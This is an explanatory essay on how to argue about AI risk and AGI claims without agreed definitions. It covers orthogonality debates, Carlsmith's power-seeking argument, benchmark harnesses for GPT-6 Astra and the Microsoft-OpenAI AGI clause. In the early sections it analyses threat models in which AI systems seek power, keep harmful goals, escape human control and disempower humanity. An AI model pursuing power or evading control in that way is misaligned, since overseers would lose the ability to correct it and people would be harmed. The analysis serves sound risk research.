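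Stephen, writing in Irish Tech News, defends Yudkowsky and Soares against a reviewer who called superintelligence the largest hole in their logic. He replies that nobody has a general definition of human intelligence either, so it is probably wrong to dismiss predictions of risk. His reply removes a bad reason for rejecting the predictions, but it doesn't show that they are correct, and Yudkowsky and Soares still have to argue for them.

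### Which steps in a risk argument need a definition

Some arguments do depend on what "intelligence" means. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct what they call the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's existence:

1. AI may realistically become superintelligent, and people could not then control it.
2. An agent with any level of intelligence can have any goals.
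3. Therefore superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

They object that the word "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, as "law" does in the argument that nature must have a lawgiver, and they say this is more than a complaint about undefined terms. The first premise concerns general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. An AI with general intelligence could reflect on its goals, as people do, and might give up the harmful ones. An AI with only instrumental intelligence might resemble AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than any human but has no information about anything beyond the board.

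This objection is fair because the choice of meaning could change the conclusion. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, offers a useful answer when he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It would judge the new goal by how many paperclips would result, so it would usually keep the old one. AlphaZero's weakness is its narrow range. An AI that could pursue its goals in business, politics and warfare might escape human control without being good at ethical reasoning.

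Part of Häggström's answer is less convincing. When a biologist asked why the AI could not recognise a worthier goal and switch to it, Häggström replied that its goal would then never have been just to make paperclips. By that reasoning, no change of behaviour could show that an AI had abandoned its final goal for a better one. The creationist's use of "kind" has the same defect. The more important question for safety is whether AI systems that start out with harmful aims are likely to keep acting on them, and a definition of intelligence cannot settle that.

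Other risk arguments hardly use the word. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and adds that "very little will rest on the term". None of the six steps in his argument requires AGI or superintelligence.

| Step | What has to be clear enough |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would help it | Which tasks count, and what counts as planning |
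| 2. People have strong incentives to build such systems | How useful the systems would be |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | What counts as seeking power |
| 4. Some of the systems people use seek power and do great damage | How much damage (Carlsmith suggests over $1 trillion) |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | How abilities turn into power |
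| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | What would make humanity's future a failure |

Carlsmith put the overall probability at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent the following year. The tasks he has in mind include scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. He admits that his threshold for them is imprecise. A low threshold makes it more likely that someone will build a qualifying system (step 1), but less likely that such a system could disempower humanity (step 5).

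Consistency matters more here than the exact threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance that systems will pass a low threshold, and a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do. The overall risk is 5.4 per cent. With a high threshold, the chances might be 50 per cent and 10 per cent, which gives a similar risk of 5 per cent. But a forecaster who thinks of the weaker systems at step 1 and the stronger ones at step 5 will multiply 90 per cent by 10 per cent and get 9 per cent. This is a numerical version of the mistake Müller and Cannon describe, and a critic can expose it by asking which systems the forecaster means.

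Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is relevant to step 5. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when AI is very capable, while Carlsmith thinks there is a disturbing chance that they will not. The two sides can argue about this without defining intelligence.

The vagueness of "planning" is a more serious problem. Carlsmith expects AI systems to seek power because power helps with almost any objective, and this reason applies only to systems that pursue objectives. His working standard is that a system plans if people can predict its behaviour by treating it as choosing actions for their expected results. He counts AlphaGo as a planner, though it understands only Go, and excludes thermostats. He was unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. He still lists unclear ideas in this area among the most likely ways for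 his argument to mislead, so a critic has a better case against "planning" than against "intelligence".

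## How to reason without an agreed definition

People who can't agree on a definition can still ask what depends on the term, restate the claim without it, adopt a working definition, check whether the claim holds under every reasonable definition, or decide where to draw the line. Each technique suits a different purpose and can go wrong in its own way. All five apply to the recent question of whether AGI arrived in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

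### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the press briefing, where OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

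Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, declared more bluntly that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*). OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such declaration of the year, and that he cited the popularity of AI agents in the first. AGI cannot arrive twice by the same standard, so he had either changed his standard or decided that his first declaration was wrong.

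A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) examined both men's statements and found that neither had given a definition, a test or a threshold. The society of AGI researchers therefore assessed Astra against existing tests and frameworks. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must converse like a person, the Society listed evidence from earlier GPT models instead of a result for Astra. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some other proposed components of general intelligence.

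The Society also warns against crediting Astra with other systems' work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it.

### Ask what depends on the term

Many decisions about Astra don't require classifying it. Bauschard (2026) argues in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that a system can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without meeting every philosopher's definition of AGI. A school deciding whether take-home essays still show what pupils can do needs to know whether Astra can write them, whatever anyone calls the model.

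An employer might care more about reliability. A Chinese article, 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for only about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Someone thinking of giving Astra a full day's work would find those figures much more helpful than being told that it is an AGI.

This technique fails when people overlook something that depends on the word. In 2025, a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have cut short some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research. If investors buy shares because Huang says AGI has arrived, his choice of word also has consequences, even though it changes nothing about Astra. Asking what depends on the term for a particular decision is therefore safer than declaring that nothing does.

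### Drop the word and restate the claim

In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky borrows a rule from a party game in which players describe something without using its name. In his example, two people argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it. Once neither may use the word "sound", one says that the tree makes the air vibrate and the other says that nobody has an experience of hearing. They find that they agree on both points.

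In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The parties stop using the disputed term and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute is not only about the word, and if they can't, it probably is. They can also give each meaning its own label, such as "AGI-1" and "AGI-2" for two meanings of "AGI", and continue the discussion.

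This test gives different results for two disagreements about AGI. Musser describes the first in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Both men know that the models can do many things and were trained on a great deal of text, so they are arguing largely about what to call AGI. They might still disagree about whether systems that learn so inefficiently can improve much further, which would be a real dispute.

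The second is between Brockman and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the model looks impressive but expects it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. People can test this prediction without defining "AGI". Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed ten very different tasks, and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Someone who dislikes the word "AGI" can still care which of the ten Astra completes.

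The replacement words may be no clearer than the original. Musser reports that Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, finds Astra fast but thinks it lacks a creative spark. "Creative spark" doesn't help much until he says what a system with one would do. Chalmers also allows that some concepts are so basic that no simpler words can replace them. Consciousness may be one. So a dispute about whether an AGI must be conscious may still be real even if someone in it can't explain "conscious" in other terms. People also can't drop a word from a contract they have already signed.

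### Adopt a working definition

To measure progress towards AGI, people have to choose a definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes ten abilities from a leading psychological model of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability is worth up to 10 percentage points, and only a total of 100 per cent counts as AGI.

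GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing long-term memories. So researchers can use the definition to judge GPT-5 overall and to see where it falls short.

Systems with the same total can have very different abilities, though. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90 per cent but could never learn a new colleague's name. A system with nine points out of ten for each ability would also score 90 per cent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition also leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills and say that their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

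Their paper is older than Astra, but a report by 虎嗅网 gives a clue to how Astra would do. It says Astra invents its own notation while solving a puzzle but cannot carry it over to later tasks. If Astra is as bad as GPT-5 at storing memories, it cannot score more than 90 per cent.

Even a numerical test leaves choices open. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player must explore to work out the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main scores for the same model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

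The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness also preserves Astra's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings. At the setting that produced 99.9 per cent, Astra scored 54.8 per cent with the standard harness, so the gap is 45 points at that setting and 37 points between the headline scores.

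Each harness is suited to a different question. The standard one treats every company's model alike, so it is better for comparing them. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra came out, argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done. That is a fair point, since human players don't forget their reasoning after every move. The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) goes too far, because a harness can't solve puzzles by itself. Still, readers need to know which harness was used for a score, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, prominently features the 99.9 per cent.

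Neither number proves that Astra is an AGI. The foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. In the same report, AI researcher Toby Walsh said the benchmark measures only one part of general intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, has a more general objection to new definitions. In *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, he recalls news reports that a robot had become self-aware because it recognised itself in a mirror. The claim is true if researchers define self-awareness as passing that test, but people who haven't heard of the definition will think the robot is self-aware in whatever sense they already use. Ng jokes that the easiest way to achieve AGI might be to redefine it, and fears that doing so would mislead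 people in the same way.

His worry is justified when the new threshold is low. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research and consulting firm Forrester, describes a first stage of AGI that works within a specific domain under close supervision. Most people who see the headline will imagine something more capable. But leaving the word undefined doesn't protect them either. Brockman and Huang gave no definition, and their remarks made headlines anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is much closer than Forrester's to what people ordinarily mean, and it doesn't support calling GPT-5 an AGI.

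A speaker can avoid most of the danger by reporting the result instead of the label. "GPT-5 scored 57 per cent on a test of ten human mental abilities" is unlikely to mislead even people who have never heard of the definition.

### Check the claim under every reasonable definition

If a claim is true on every reasonable definition, people can accept it without choosing one. The idea comes from supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that the philosopher Kit Fine developed in 1975. We could reasonably draw a sharp line for "bald" in many places. A man with no hair is bald wherever we draw it, so on this theory "he is bald" is true. For a borderline man the answer changes with the line, so the sentence is neither true nor false. Some claims about him are still true, for example that if he is bald, so is a man with the same pattern of hair but less of it.

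The theory also offers a reply to the sorites paradox. Wherever we draw the line for "heap", removing one grain will at some point turn a heap into something else. So the rule that a heap minus one grain is still a heap is false. But on this theory, it is true that some exact number of grains makes the smallest heap, though this is not true of any particular number. Many philosophers find this odd result hard to accept.

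With "AGI" we have to compare different meanings as well as different places to draw a line, but the method is the same. Besides the definitions from Hendrycks and colleagues and the ARC Prize Foundation, four others are worth including:

- Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.
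- *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, rates systems on two scales, which Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, explains as how many tasks a system can do and how well it does them. The lowest level, "emerging AGI", requires only about the performance of an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper placed ChatGPT there.
- OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
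- Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home.

The charter's standard is hard to apply to Astra. According to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work. It is also unclear how much the standard includes physical work such as plumbing, which is economically valuable but which a language model cannot do. The charter says only "work", but Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's public definition as covering cognitive tasks.

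| Definition | Was Astra an AGI? | Did AGI first arrive with Astra? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | No, it had arrived by 2023 |
| Google DeepMind's lowest level | Yes | No, it had arrived by 2023 |
| ARC Prize | Not shown | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | Probably not |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | Not shown |
| Coffee test | Not without a robot | No |

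Whether Astra is an AGI depends on the definition, but none of the six definitions supports the claim that AGI first arrived with Astra. Under the undemanding ones, AGI arrived years earlier, and nobody has shown that Astra meets the demanding ones. Defending Huang's statement as news would require a standard that Astra met and earlier models did not. Other claims hold under all six definitions, such as the claim that there was no AGI in 2015.

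The same check works inside a single definition. Hendrycks and colleagues gave all ten abilities equal weight, and critics may object that they had no special reason to. GPT-5 would still miss 100 per cent under any weighting that counted even one of the eight abilities in which it fell short of full marks.

People can misuse this technique by treating disagreement as a negative answer. 虎嗅网 argues that if Astra had crossed the threshold, the dispute would have ended, so the size of the dispute shows that Astra is not AGI. That doesn't follow, because the definitions disagree about "Astra is not an AGI" just as much as they do about "Astra is an AGI". Going by the majority of rows in the table would be no better, because anyone could change the majority by adding definitions of one kind.

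The result also depends on which definitions we count as reasonable. Forrester treats Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that the first stage of AGI, as Forrester defines it, is arriving, so including that definition would weaken the conclusion about when AGI arrived. A good reason to leave it out is that a system that works only within a specific domain is not general. At the other extreme, if someone insisted that an AGI must have a soul, hardly any claim about AGI would pass. Anyone who uses this technique should list the definitions they tried and explain why they rejected any of them.

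### Fix a line where a rule needs one

A contract may require a yes-or-no answer even when the ordinary meaning of a word doesn't provide one. The parties can then set a cutoff, as a country does when it makes 18 the voting age. Officials need a definite rule for who can vote, even though people don't become politically mature on their 18th birthday.

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a clear threshold for AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that for years Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose to settle when that had happened. In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100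 billion. The Decoder describes this profit test as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

The $100 billion figure made sense as a way of protecting investors, because it was the amount they stood to receive, but it was a poor definition of AGI. If several companies built machines that could do every job better than people, and competition kept prices low, OpenAI's machine might never earn $100 billion and so would never count as an AGI.

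The profit threshold was also less precise than it looked, because somebody had to judge whether a system could generate the profits before it had done so. Fortune reported that OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. According to OpenAI (2025), a new agreement in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. That dealt with the conflict of interest, but the experts would still have had to apply a disputed concept with billions of dollars at stake.

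In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on fixed dates. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, and OpenAI will continue to share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer had any effect, which fits Brockman's remark at the Astra briefing. A date is a cruder criterion than a definition, and it may disadvantage one company if the technology advances much faster or slower than they expected. But neither company now has to establish whether Astra is AGI to know when the payments stop.
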